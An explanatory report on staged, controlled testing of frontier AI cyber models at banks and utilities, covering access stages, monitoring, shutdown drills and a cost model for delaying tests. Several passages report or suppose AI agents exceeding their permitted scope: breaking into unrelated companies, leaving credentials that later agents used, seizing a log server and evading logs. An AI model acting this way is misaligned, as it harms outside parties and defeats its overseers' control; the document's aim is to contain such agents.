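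Breeden went further in her June speech, asking whether key firms should need completely separate systems to switch to, or the ability to rebuild core systems quickly from "bare metal" (empty machines). She also mentioned arrangements in which one institution takes over another's basic functions, as in a Ukrainian banking programme from 2022. When she returned to the idea in October, supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to examine bare-metal plans, according to Cyprus Mail, but none of these measures was a requirement.

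A separate system keeps payments moving during an incident, while a rebuild leaves customers waiting until it is finished. Either would be expensive, and requiring one before a bank could scan a copy of its code offline would make little sense. But a supervisor has good reason to require an independent way to keep payments going before tests on live payment systems. The separate system shouldn't share passwords or administrators with the main one, because an agent that took over one system might then reach the other.

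### Capacity to repair

CMORG expects the time available for repairs to fall from weeks to days, and sometimes hours, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* reports that CMORG also advises firms to agree emergency repair procedures in advance and to use temporary protections when they can't patch immediately.

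Firms told the FCA that even after experts had rejected a substantial proportion of the flaws a model reported, the genuine ones could put considerable pressure on repair teams. Models can also combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so a bank that repairs only the flaws with the highest severity ratings may remain exposed. Andrew Bailey warned in the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* that a surge of hurried patches could become a source of systemic risk even without an attacker, because each change can cause errors or outages.

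Suppose the payments bank's 200 runs produce 320 reports and specialists reject three-quarters of them. If engineers can safely repair eight flaws a week, the remaining 80 will take ten weeks. Until then, the bank holds a list of working attacks on itself. The bank would be safer if it set a limit of, say, 24 unrepaired flaws, which is three weeks' work, and paused the search whenever the backlog reached that number. Suppliers need a similar check, because some have fewer engineers than the banks that depend on them.

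### What threat-led penetration tests offer

Banks already let outsiders attack their live systems. The Bank of England started CBEST, its threat-led penetration testing programme, in 2014, and EU central banks adopted a common method, TIBER-EU, in 2018. DORA has since made such tests compulsory for the EU's most important financial firms, normally at least every three years. Specialists work out who might attack the bank and how, and testers then imitate those attackers. The EU rules require this stage to last at least 12 weeks.

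Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test, because it is meant to show whether the staff who defend the bank's systems would notice a real attack. The control team assesses the risks beforehand, stays in contact with the testers and can suspend their work. The EU rules require external testers to carry professional indemnity insurance and have relevant experience, including at least five years for the leader of the testing team. The rules also require the bank to guard against risks such as testers adding out-of-scope systems to the test or deliberately interrupting critical functions.

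A bank can use the control team and the risk assessment for an AI agent with few changes. It should also copy the "leg-up", which is information or access that the control team can give human testers when they get stuck so that the test can continue. The harness can let a stuck agent report that it has found nothing and wait for a person to give it a hint or end the run. This option could make the agent somewhat less likely to leave its scope.

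Agents can't be trusted on the same basis as human testers. An agent that breaks the rules risks nothing comparable to the lost career or prison sentence a person could face. A human tester's references describe the person who will do the work, but a model's track record may describe earlier versions if the bank receives one released last week. A control team that speaks to a few testers every day also can't supervise 100 agents the same way.

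Using an AI agent also changes how the test is kept secret. Human testers can telephone the control team when something breaks, but an agent needs someone watching it from the first minute. The control team therefore has to run its own monitoring without alerting the defenders.

A bank can avoid many of these problems by giving the agent to a human test team as a tool. The agent proposes attacks, and the testers decide which to carry out. Testing is somewhat slower, but the testers still apply their experience and remain legally responsible.

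### What first-in-human drug trials offer

The first human dose of a new drug can have effects that nobody predicted. European guidance on first-in-human trials calls for laboratory evidence, usually including animal studies, before any volunteer takes the drug. The starting dose is low, and one volunteer normally takes it before the others. The trial plan sets out which results will stop the dosing.

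One of the two accidents that helped to shape these rules happened in London in 2006, when six volunteers received an antibody called TGN1412 about ten minutes apart. All six suffered organ failure, though the dose was 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated. A longer gap after the first volunteer could have spared the other five.

In a 2016 drug trial in Rennes, France, a volunteer taking BIA 10-2474 went to hospital one evening, and staff gave the rest of his group another dose the next morning. The hospitalized volunteer died a week later. Dozens of earlier volunteers had taken the drug, mostly at lower doses, without serious harm. OpenAI's responders made a similar mistake in June 2026 when they let a run continue after an alert.

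A bank can space out its runs in the same way, starting one agent, waiting for the run to end and checking the transcript against the network logs before starting more. A supervisor can do the same across the sector by letting one bank go first and asking it to share what happened, perhaps through the Bank of England's forum.

The comparison with drugs is weakest on dose. A drug's effects usually increase with the dose, so a mild reaction can be an early sign of a severe one, but an agent's power can jump when it obtains a single password. The agent may behave perfectly offline because it has no opportunity to misbehave, in which case 20 clean offline runs are little evidence of what it would do with a network connection. Before each new stage, the bank therefore needs evidence about the barriers that will contain the agent at that stage, as well as a good record from the previous one.

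Drug trials also differ from tests of AI agents because a body normally clears a drug, whereas agents have left behind passwords and accounts that later agents used. Volunteers in a drug trial agree to the risks they take, but a bank's customers and outsiders whom an agent might attack have not agreed to any.

### The FCA's live tests

In Britain, the FCA already works with firms as they test AI in real markets. Its AI Live Testing programme began with seven firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and many of the first applications were in retail finance (FCA announcement of the cohort). Eight more firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, started testing in April 2026. Their projects include payments made by agents and detecting money laundering (FCA, 2026). Advai, a London company that tests AI systems, provides technical help.

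The programme has not yet produced evidence of how often such trials go wrong. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, after the second group finishes. On 19 October it published 20 short case studies of good and poor practice. These draw on AI Live Testing, ordinary supervision and other projects, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), so it is hard to tell which lessons came from the live tests.

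Poor practice at some UK firms resembles what happened in the 2026 incidents. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some firms added governance only after deployment or didn't adapt their monitoring when a system changed. Others had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI. At firms that had deployed tools too early, staff had no clear way to escalate risks when they emerged, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026).

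These lessons are a reason to set the stop rules and the chain of command before a test. They don't show whether a bank can contain an agent that is good at hacking, because the published projects are trials of operational tasks such as customer support and payments. The firms also applied to take part and had the regulator's help, so they may be better prepared than most.

The FCA wants firms to report significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). But the British incident-reporting rules that take effect in March 2027 don't require firms to report near misses, as Mondaq's *Operational Resilience* points out. A supervisor should make near-miss reports a condition of test access, since AISI's most useful finding about Mythos 5 came from a near miss, an attack that failed because a software maintainer rejected the agent's code.

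### Four stages of access

The security test stages below combine the control team and rules of a penetration test with the spacing and stopping rules of a drug trial. No regulator has adopted them.

| Stage | Evidence before entry | Stop the test if | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copied code offline | Signed inventory, code free of working passwords, secure store for findings, tried shutdown | A command reaches anything beyond the permitted connection | The inventory proves wrong: repeat the entry checks |
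| 2. Isolated replica | Checked records from stage 1, failed attempt to break out, working reset between runs, timed night drill | An agent takes over a control, contacts another agent outside the permitted channel or evades the logs | An action reaches a system outside the replica: return to stage 1 |
| 3. Live systems, read-only | Checked records from the replica, including runs that found nothing; proof that the agent can't write; tested backup | The agent tries to change something, or a live system slows down | The harness changes, or the live system differs from the replica in an important way: return to stage 2 |
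| 4. Live systems, approved actions | Rehearsal of each action on the replica, named approver, way to undo the action, independent way to keep payments going | Anyone or anything acts without approval, or an action has an unexpected effect | An action has an unexpected effect: return to stage 2 and rehearse it again |

At every stage, the bank should also pause testing when the number of unrepaired flaws reaches its limit or when nobody is available to monitor the tests. The bank goes back to stage 1 if the developer removes a safeguard or supplies a new version of the model, however small the developer says the change is.

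A bank that starts over with every new version might never finish. Mythos 5.1 came out 21 weeks after Mythos Preview, while four stages of six weeks each would take 24 weeks. The bank can save time by reusing evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as the inventory and the backup test, but it has to check the barriers again if the new version is better at hacking. It can also ask the developer to keep the old version available until the test ends, since a delay leaves flaws unrepaired for longer.

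Even read-only access to a live system carries risks. Too many read requests can overload an old machine, and the agent may find a password in the files it reads. If possible, the bank should send the agent copies of configuration files and logs through a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction, so that the agent can learn about the live system without being able to send it anything.

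Many banks could reasonably stop after the second or third stage. An exploit that works on a good replica usually justifies a repair, and running it again on the live system adds risk. The fourth stage is mainly useful for testing whether the live defences block an attack and whether staff notice it.

An operational trial applies the stages to the bank's ordinary work. An agent that matches payments would start with invented records, move to a replica, and then make suggestions about live payments for staff to compare with their own decisions. In the last stage, it could carry out small transactions. In its draft practices, the FSB suggests human approval or two authorisations for transactions above certain amounts, limits on direct access to payment systems, and an audit trail.

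### The payments bank goes through the stages

The payments bank originally asked to start at the second stage, with 200 runs on an isolated copy of its payment system. Its supervisor asks it to begin with 20 runs on copied code. While preparing the copy, staff find 11 working passwords in old scripts and change them all on the live system. The bank runs the first agent alone and checks its record before starting the other 19 runs, which finish without incident.

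Before moving to the replica, the bank holds a drill. At two in the morning, a member of the control team sends a request from the agent's machine to an unlisted address. The staff on duty notice after 50 minutes, although the plan allows ten. The bank adds an automatic cut-off and repeats the drill, and the connection closes within seconds.

In run 131 on the replica, an agent takes over the server that stores the logs. This counts as an out-of-scope action even though nothing leaves the site. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be a 12 percent chance of at least one such action in 131 runs, so the event doesn't refute the bank's claim. The test stops anyway, because the bank can no longer trust the logs. The bank moves them to a machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones, has the independent team try to break out again, and restarts the count of clean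 runs.

The replica runs resume, pausing several times while engineers catch up with repairs. When the runs are complete, the bank sends copies of its live configuration through a data diode. From these copies, the agent finds that two live servers run an older version of the software than the replica does, with flaws that tests on the replica couldn't have revealed. The bank updates both servers and corrects the replica, then returns to stage 2 to test the difference.

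During the next read-only stage, the developer replaces the model. The bank keeps its inventory, drill results and backup test, but the new version has to start with copied code, and the bank has to get new propensity results from the developer. This delays the bank by several weeks.

For the fourth stage, the bank hires human penetration testers and approves three actions, each rehearsed on the replica. The testers carry them out on a Sunday, with a separate system ready to handle urgent payments. The agent can watch the results but can't send commands. After the second action, the agent proposes a fourth action that would probably reveal more about the flaw. The control team refuses because nobody has rehearsed it, and schedules it for the replica instead.

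### Power and water

These stages suit a utility's office network, but they work less well for operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Mistakes there can cause damage such as a burst water main, which can't be reversed the way a bank can often reverse a wrong payment. After a gas outage, a utility's crews may have to visit homes to make sure appliances are safe before they restore the supply.

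Replicas are also much less accurate. A plant may depend on controllers that nobody sells any more, connected to pumps and turbines too large and expensive to duplicate. A simulator can reproduce the normal flow of water or electricity and still miss how an old controller reacts to a malformed message. That kind of reaction froze or disturbed equipment in the accidents that NIST describes in SP 800-82.

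The same NIST document suggests that operators take production equipment offline or copy it, as far as feasible, before actively scanning it, and use planned outages if they have to take it offline. NIST's 2023 framework for managing AI risk calls for a way to disengage or deactivate an AI system that isn't performing as intended. In a plant, disconnecting the AI can be dangerous if it leaves a valve in the wrong position, so the shutdown drill must end with operators in manual control and the equipment in a safe state.

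In December 2025 CISA, the US cyber defence agency, its Australian counterpart and other agencies published principles for using AI in operational technology. The agencies favour designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access to it. They also warn that operators who rely on AI can lose manual skills, and advise against letting language models make safety decisions. According to TechInformed, CISA, the US National Security Agency and Australian and other partners added guidance in May 2026 advising organisations not to give AI agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems.

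The December principles mostly concern AI that helps to run a plant. An agent that searches for ways to attack the plant is a different case, because a successful test may be the thing that breaks the equipment. An energy or water regulator therefore has to adapt the stages:

- **Copied code offline** works almost as well as at a bank. The utility can give the agent controller software and configuration files without connecting it to any equipment.
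- **The replica** should include real spare controllers connected to a simulation of the physical process. Testers should record every type of equipment that the replica lacks, because clean runs provide no evidence about it.
- **Read-only access** should mean recorded network traffic that reaches the agent through a data diode. The agent shouldn't send even a ping to live equipment.
- **Approved actions** should take place only during planned maintenance, on equipment that crews have physically separated from the process. A person who knows the plant should carry them out, with someone beside the equipment who can stop it by hand.

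Safety systems, which shut equipment down before it explodes or overheats, should stay outside the scope of any live test. In 2017, attackers tampering with the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant shut down part of it, apparently by accident. A utility that suspects a flaw in a safety controller can test a spare on a bench.

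## Deciding between testing early and waiting for more evidence

Four stages of six weeks each would keep a bank testing for almost half a year. In that time, an attacker could find a flaw before the agent finds it and engineers repair it. The bank could start sooner or skip stages, but it would know less about the model and the test site, so the test would be more likely to do damage. Someone has to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of damage from the test, ideally for everyone who depends on the bank as well as for the bank itself.

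### What early testers found and repaired

By 22 May, about six weeks after Project Glasswing launched, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found over 10,000 software flaws they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than human testers'. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

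Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Specialists, mostly from outside firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview had rated serious and confirmed 91 percent as real and 62 percent as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, but only 75 had a patch. That number is low partly because many of the reports were recent and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Still, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

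Banks have said less about their results. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank had added 1,000 contractors to the 3,000 people it already had in this area (ITPro's *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*). Jamie Dimon thought JPMorgan Chase had hundreds of people on the work full time (TechRadar's *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws*). Moynihan did not say how serious the flaws were (Cybernews' *Bank of America hires 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Mythos*), and the couple of hundred million dollars Bank of America spent in the third quarter also covered work on money-laundering rules. These figures give a rough idea of what the repairs cost, but they don't measure how many attacks the repairs prevented. Mythos Preview did help one Glasswing bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million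 transfer, which is a measurable success, but in fraud detection rather than in finding flaws.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla's result suggests otherwise, although Mozilla may also have become better at using such models between the two versions. Schneier also objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. This objection is fair. Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security firm VulnCheck, who tracks the project, found that Anthropic had gone more than three months without updating its public ledger of disclosed flaws.

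Schneier's first point matters for the timing of a test, because early access helps a bank only to the extent that the restricted model can do more than the models it can already buy. In three weeks, Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. A bank waiting for a restricted model can use a public one to patch its code in the meantime.

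### How soon attackers could catch up

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

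The two ends of the estimate come from different tests. On short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, did worse on the same simulation than a closed model seven months older that was not at the frontier, so its lag there was longer than the headline estimate. However, AISI estimated that a full run would cost $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6.

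If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between August and November 2026. AISI warned against reading its result this way because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps. Its caution looked sensible later in July, when UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, well below the latest frontier models. Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

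The lag is a rough guide to how long a bank has before attackers get a comparable model. If the lag is five months and the bank needs three months to search and repair its systems, it can spend two months gathering evidence first. But AISI measured the lag only for open-weight models. An attacker who jailbreaks a closed model or steals a login for one doesn't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up.

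Some attacks also need much less skill than Mythos has. A patch shows an attacker which part of the code was faulty, and current models can quickly work backwards from it. In November, Google described at least one criminal or state operation that no longer needed a human to turn a new patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Test access does not reduce this danger, so the bank has to install its suppliers' patches promptly whether or not it has the model.

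### Repairs that cause outages

Installing patches too quickly can cause outages. In a July letter to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, Bailey (2026) described three scenarios the Bank of England had used to consider how frontier AI might affect financial stability. Cyber risk varied between them, but his warning about such outages applied to all three, because in each one firms could have many more flaws to assess and repair.

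Bailey told firms to plan for a lasting need to patch faster. Moynihan expects the work to shrink: "Once you patch, you don't have to patch as much." Both could be right, because the number of old flaws should fall as banks fix them, but better models will find flaws that today's models miss, and programmers will introduce new ones.

In July, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, explained in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that banks have relied on delays at several points. Researchers often give a supplier up to 90 days to prepare a patch before they publish a serious flaw, and attackers have then needed time to build an exploit. The ESRB thinks frontier models could cut the time before widespread attacks from weeks to hours. A bank would then have to choose between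 patching quickly, which may break something, and testing the patch properly while the flaw stays open.

JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had outages in the week of 16 November, which a spokesperson for US Senator Mark Warner linked to botched patches (Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*). JPMorgan blamed a software bug in its internal hardware systems and ruled out a cyber incident, according to Free Press Journal's *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions*. Both accounts could be true, since a patch can introduce a bug. Jonathan Gould, head of the OCC, called the JPMorgan outage "an isolated incident", though his agency planned to look into it more deeply (Vicens and Anand (2026), in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages*). Until it has done so, the outages are only suggestive evidence for Bailey's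 warning.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, told Forlini that companies have to go through a phase of such disruption. He compared it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is better than letting it collapse. That is a good reason to repair a flaw that attackers are likely to use, but a weaker reason to rush every repair. According to VulnCheck, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of the about 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026. The real number is presumably higher, but a bank that knows which flaws attackers favour can repair those first and test the other patches properly.

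### A simple model of the delay

The payments bank can start testing on its replica now, or first spend some time getting the developer's propensity results and checking the site. Its choice depends on six quantities:

- h0 is the chance that the test causes serious harm if it starts now.
- h1 is that chance after the delay.
- D is the damage from such harm.
- a is the monthly chance that an attacker gets in through the kind of flaw the test looks for.
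- r is the share of that risk the bank would remove, by finding the flaws and repairing them in time.
- L is the loss from a successful attack.

Waiting saves (h0 − h1) × D, once. It costs a × r × L for every month the bank waits. So waiting pays if the delay is shorter than:

(h0 − h1) × D / (a × r × L)

Suppose that h0 is 2 percent, h1 is 0.5 percent and D is £50 million. The delay saves £750,000. If a is 0.5 percent, r is 0.4 and L is £200 million, each month of waiting costs £400,000, so the delay is worthwhile only if it lasts less than about 1.9 months. If the bank can repair only a quarter as much, so that r is 0.1, each month costs £100,000 and the limit rises to 7.5 months.

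All these figures are invented, and the table shows how much the answer depends on them.

| Case | Saved by waiting | Cost per month | Longest delay that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | £750,000 | £400,000 | 1.9 months |
| The bank repairs a quarter as much (r = 0.1) | £750,000 | £100,000 | 7.5 months |
| Attacks are twice as likely (a = 1%) | £750,000 | £800,000 | 0.9 months |
| The test uses copied code offline (h0 = 0.2%, h1 = 0.05%, r = 0.3) | £75,000 | £300,000 | About a week |

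The last case is why the payments bank should rarely delay the first stage of access. An agent working offline on copied code can do little damage and can still find many of the flaws.

A delay also has to reduce the chance of harm to be worthwhile. If the bank spends two months in a queue and learns nothing about the model or the site, h1 equals h0 and the delay only adds cost. Even useful checks tend to bring smaller gains over time. Suppose the first month of checks cuts the chance of harm from 2 to 1 percent, which reduces the expected loss by £500,000, and the second cuts it to 0.5 percent, which reduces the expected loss by another £250,000. If each month of delay costs £400,000, only the first is worth the wait.

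The value of a is easy to get wrong because repairs take time. If searching and repairing take three months, a bank that starts in July instead of June finishes in October instead of September. The delay leaves it exposed during September, so a should be the chance of attack in that month. If attackers are catching up, a bank that bases a on today's quiet conditions will underestimate the risk of waiting.

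### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is damage to other institutions. In the 2026 incidents, agents under test broke into companies that had nothing to do with the tests. A bank that counts only its own losses will therefore set D too low and test too early. It will also set L too low, because an attack that stops a payments bank also stops its customers' payments, but by a smaller factor, since the bank already bears much of that loss itself. Suppose that counting everyone's losses quadruples D to £200 million and doubles L to £400 million. Waiting then saves £3 million and costs £800,000 a month, so it is worthwhile for up to 3.75 months, twice as long as on the bank's own figures.

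If outsiders' losses raised D and L in the same proportion, the answer would stay at 1.9 months. A supervisor should therefore check both D and L before telling a bank at the centre of the payment system to slow down.

Shared software would have the opposite effect, leading a bank to test too little or too late. The ESRB notes that many financial institutions use the same or very similar technology, so one flaw could let attackers into many of them at once. A bank that finds and reports such a flaw protects its competitors, but the formula doesn't count that benefit.

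The formula also omits outages caused by repairs. Suppose the search leads to 80 repairs, and each has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a £5 million outage if engineers rush. The expected cost is £800,000. If time to prepare would halve that chance, the preparation saves £400,000, and the longest worthwhile delay rises from 1.9 to 2.9 months. But the bank could get much of the same saving by starting the search now and releasing the repairs at a pace its engineers can manage.

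Nobody knows *a* precisely. By VulnCheck's figures, attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of disclosed flaws, but that is a worldwide rate per flaw, not a rate per bank per month. The bank should try several values of *a*. If waiting is better at all of them, or at none, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If the answer depends on the value used, the bank needs better intelligence about attackers more than another month of propensity tests.

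### The case for hurrying

British and American supervisors have asked banks to use frontier AI to find flaws. In a joint statement in May, the British authorities said the models have better cyber skills than a skilled practitioner and work faster and at lower cost (Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The US Treasury wanted to use Mythos to search its own systems for flaws, according to American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos*.

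These officials think that a is high and rising. They may well be right, but the harm from waiting also depends on r, which is low at a bank that already has more flaws than it can repair. Pressing such a bank to find more flaws would mainly lengthen its list of working exploits. An official who wants banks to test now should first ask each one how many repairs it can safely make in a week.

Some critics object to the restrictions themselves. Rob Thomas, a senior vice president at IBM, argued in April that "security improves more often through scrutiny than through concealment". IBM was not a Glasswing member, so it had a commercial reason to say this, but the principle has a good record in software, where outsiders often find flaws that developers missed. It applies less well to a model that writes exploits, because releasing the model helps people attack everyone else's programs as well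 as repair the model itself. Scrutiny alone also doesn't produce repairs, as the 75 patches for 530 reported flaws show.

Thomas's argument is stronger for information about the model. Run counts, failure rates and the number of flaws repaired would let outsiders check a developer's claims without giving anyone the ability to attack.

Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, a Glasswing member, wanted access spread beyond "the few with the cash and the headcount". He was concerned about the maintainers of open-source code, which banks also depend on. A maintainer who repairs a widely used library protects thousands of companies, so the case for giving maintainers early access is at least as strong as the case for including another large bank. Maintainers would need money and engineers along with the model.

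European governments and central banks object to being left out. When the ESRB wrote its July report, Anthropic had just withdrawn its latest models from everyone under the American export order. The ESRB concluded that EU institutions can't assume early access to future models and that a foreign government could use access as leverage. In the mildest of its three hypothetical scenarios, criminals get hold of limited versions while EU banks have no approved access. Most banks suffer only minor losses, but the authorities put one into resolution, the process for winding up or restructuring a failing bank.

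The complaint is fair. The excluded banks did not choose to wait, and few could use the time to gather evidence about a model they did not have, so the delay hurt them and brought almost no benefit. But equal access would not make any test safer, and giving every bank the model on the same day would lose the chance to learn from the first few. Supervisors could instead limit how long the first group has exclusive access and require it to share what it learns with the other banks.

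### The case for holding back

In May, Anthropic said it was restricting Mythos-class models because no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Bailey agrees that some restriction is an important part of managing the risk. In terms of the model, restriction keeps *a* low for everyone, and the banks in the programme can make repairs while it stays low.

That benefit lasts about as long as attackers lag behind, and a bank outside the programme gets only part of it. Restricting access also gives the companies that have the model a commercial advantage. Moynihan warned that the companies developing the software also want to sell banks their services. These concerns don't make the restriction wrong, but they do mean that a developer should have to say what it will do with the months it gains. Anthropic's answer, in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, is to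 shift its support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them, which is where the shortage is.

Other experts think the threat is overstated. AISI's April tests had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview failed in simulated industrial environments. Robin Vince, chief executive of BNY, called the model an "entirely predictable evolution" (S&P Global, 2026). According to Bailey's letter, advanced models still struggled to work reliably and covertly in demanding real conditions and were expensive to run at scale.

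If the sceptics are right, a is lower and waiting is worthwhile for longer. Halving a to 0.25 percent doubles the longest worthwhile delay to 3.75 months. But evidence of this kind goes out of date quickly. By late May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had solved both of AISI's cyber ranges, apparently including the industrial one. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was taking over the much harder Zero Energy range in every run. The tests still have a serious gap because they include no defenders, which is a reason to doubt that a well-run bank would be compromised in a day. That doubt does little to justify delaying the search for flaws in a badly defended bank.

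Some supervisors instead put recovery first because they assume that some attacks will succeed. Bailey, like Breeden, was considering whether some critical services need a stand-in facility. In *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, Bailey (2026) adds that the Bank makes firms prove through stress tests and penetration tests that they can patch and recover.

The model supports this view. If better recovery halves both D and L, waiting saves £375,000 instead of £750,000 and costs £200,000 a month instead of £400,000, so the longest worthwhile delay is still 1.9 months. Better recovery therefore doesn't help the bank decide when to test, but it halves the loss from testing too early or too late, which is valuable when nobody can estimate a. However, it won't bring back stolen data, and a separate payment facility may take longer to build than attackers need to catch up, so a bank shouldn't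 postpone an offline search until the facility is ready.

### Choices between full access and none

A bank can reduce the cost of waiting without running the restricted model. If another measure removes half of the risk that the full test would remove, each further month of waiting costs £200,000 instead of £400,000, and the bank can justify waiting up to 3.75 months to gather evidence.

Using a publicly available model is the easiest such measure. The bank can search its own code with one, clear its backlog and practise the whole process, from finding a flaw to repairing it. When the bank gets the stronger model, its engineers will already know how many reports they can handle. Agents built on public models can also act outside their permitted scope, so the bank still needs the controls for an offline test.

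Suppliers with access to the model can pass on the benefits to banks as patches. In May, the Dutch bank ING was working with vendors in the Glasswing group, and the Swiss bank UBS was in close contact with technology partners that were testing Mythos. Wong (2026) reports in *FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws* that FIS, which supplies software to banks, has moved to monthly security patches and is more than doubling its cybersecurity spending. These patches protect banks that will never have the model, but they don't fix code that a bank wrote itself, which is often the oldest and least examined part of its systems.

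An AI security institute could also run the test on a bank's behalf. The bank would send a copy of its code with the passwords removed, the institute would search it for flaws on its own isolated machines, and a few named people at the bank would receive the findings. Small banks that can't build a test site would benefit most. If many banks use the same software, the institute could search it once for all of them.

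This would be new work for AISI, which has published evaluations of models but not of banks' software. It would need more staff, and people from the bank to explain how the code is used. Its records of unrepaired flaws at many banks would be a valuable target for spies. AISI's test site would also have to pass the same checks as a bank's, because AISI's own agents attacked outsiders in July. The arrangement would fail whenever a developer withheld a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. AISI would also have a conflict of interest, because it would depend on developers' goodwill to serve banks and might hesitate to publish bad results about their models. A separate team with its own contract for access would reduce that risk.

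The ESRB suggests that the industry could extend its joint security initiatives to cover the use of frontier models. A shared centre that the banks own would avoid the institute's conflict of interest and spread the fixed costs, which are hardest for small institutions to bear. But the largest banks already have access and would have little reason to pay for it, so a supervisor might have to make them contribute.

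Banks can also share findings without sharing the model. A bank with access that finds a flaw in common software should tell the supplier first, and the supplier can then warn other users. The warning should say which product is affected and how to protect it, but leave out the exploit. Once the patch is public, attackers can work backwards from it to find the flaw, so the supplier could give critical institutions temporary protections a few days earlier, such as a setting that blocks the vulnerable function. Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, though. A central bank is well placed to keep the list of recipients, since it knows which institutions would do the most damage to others if they failed.
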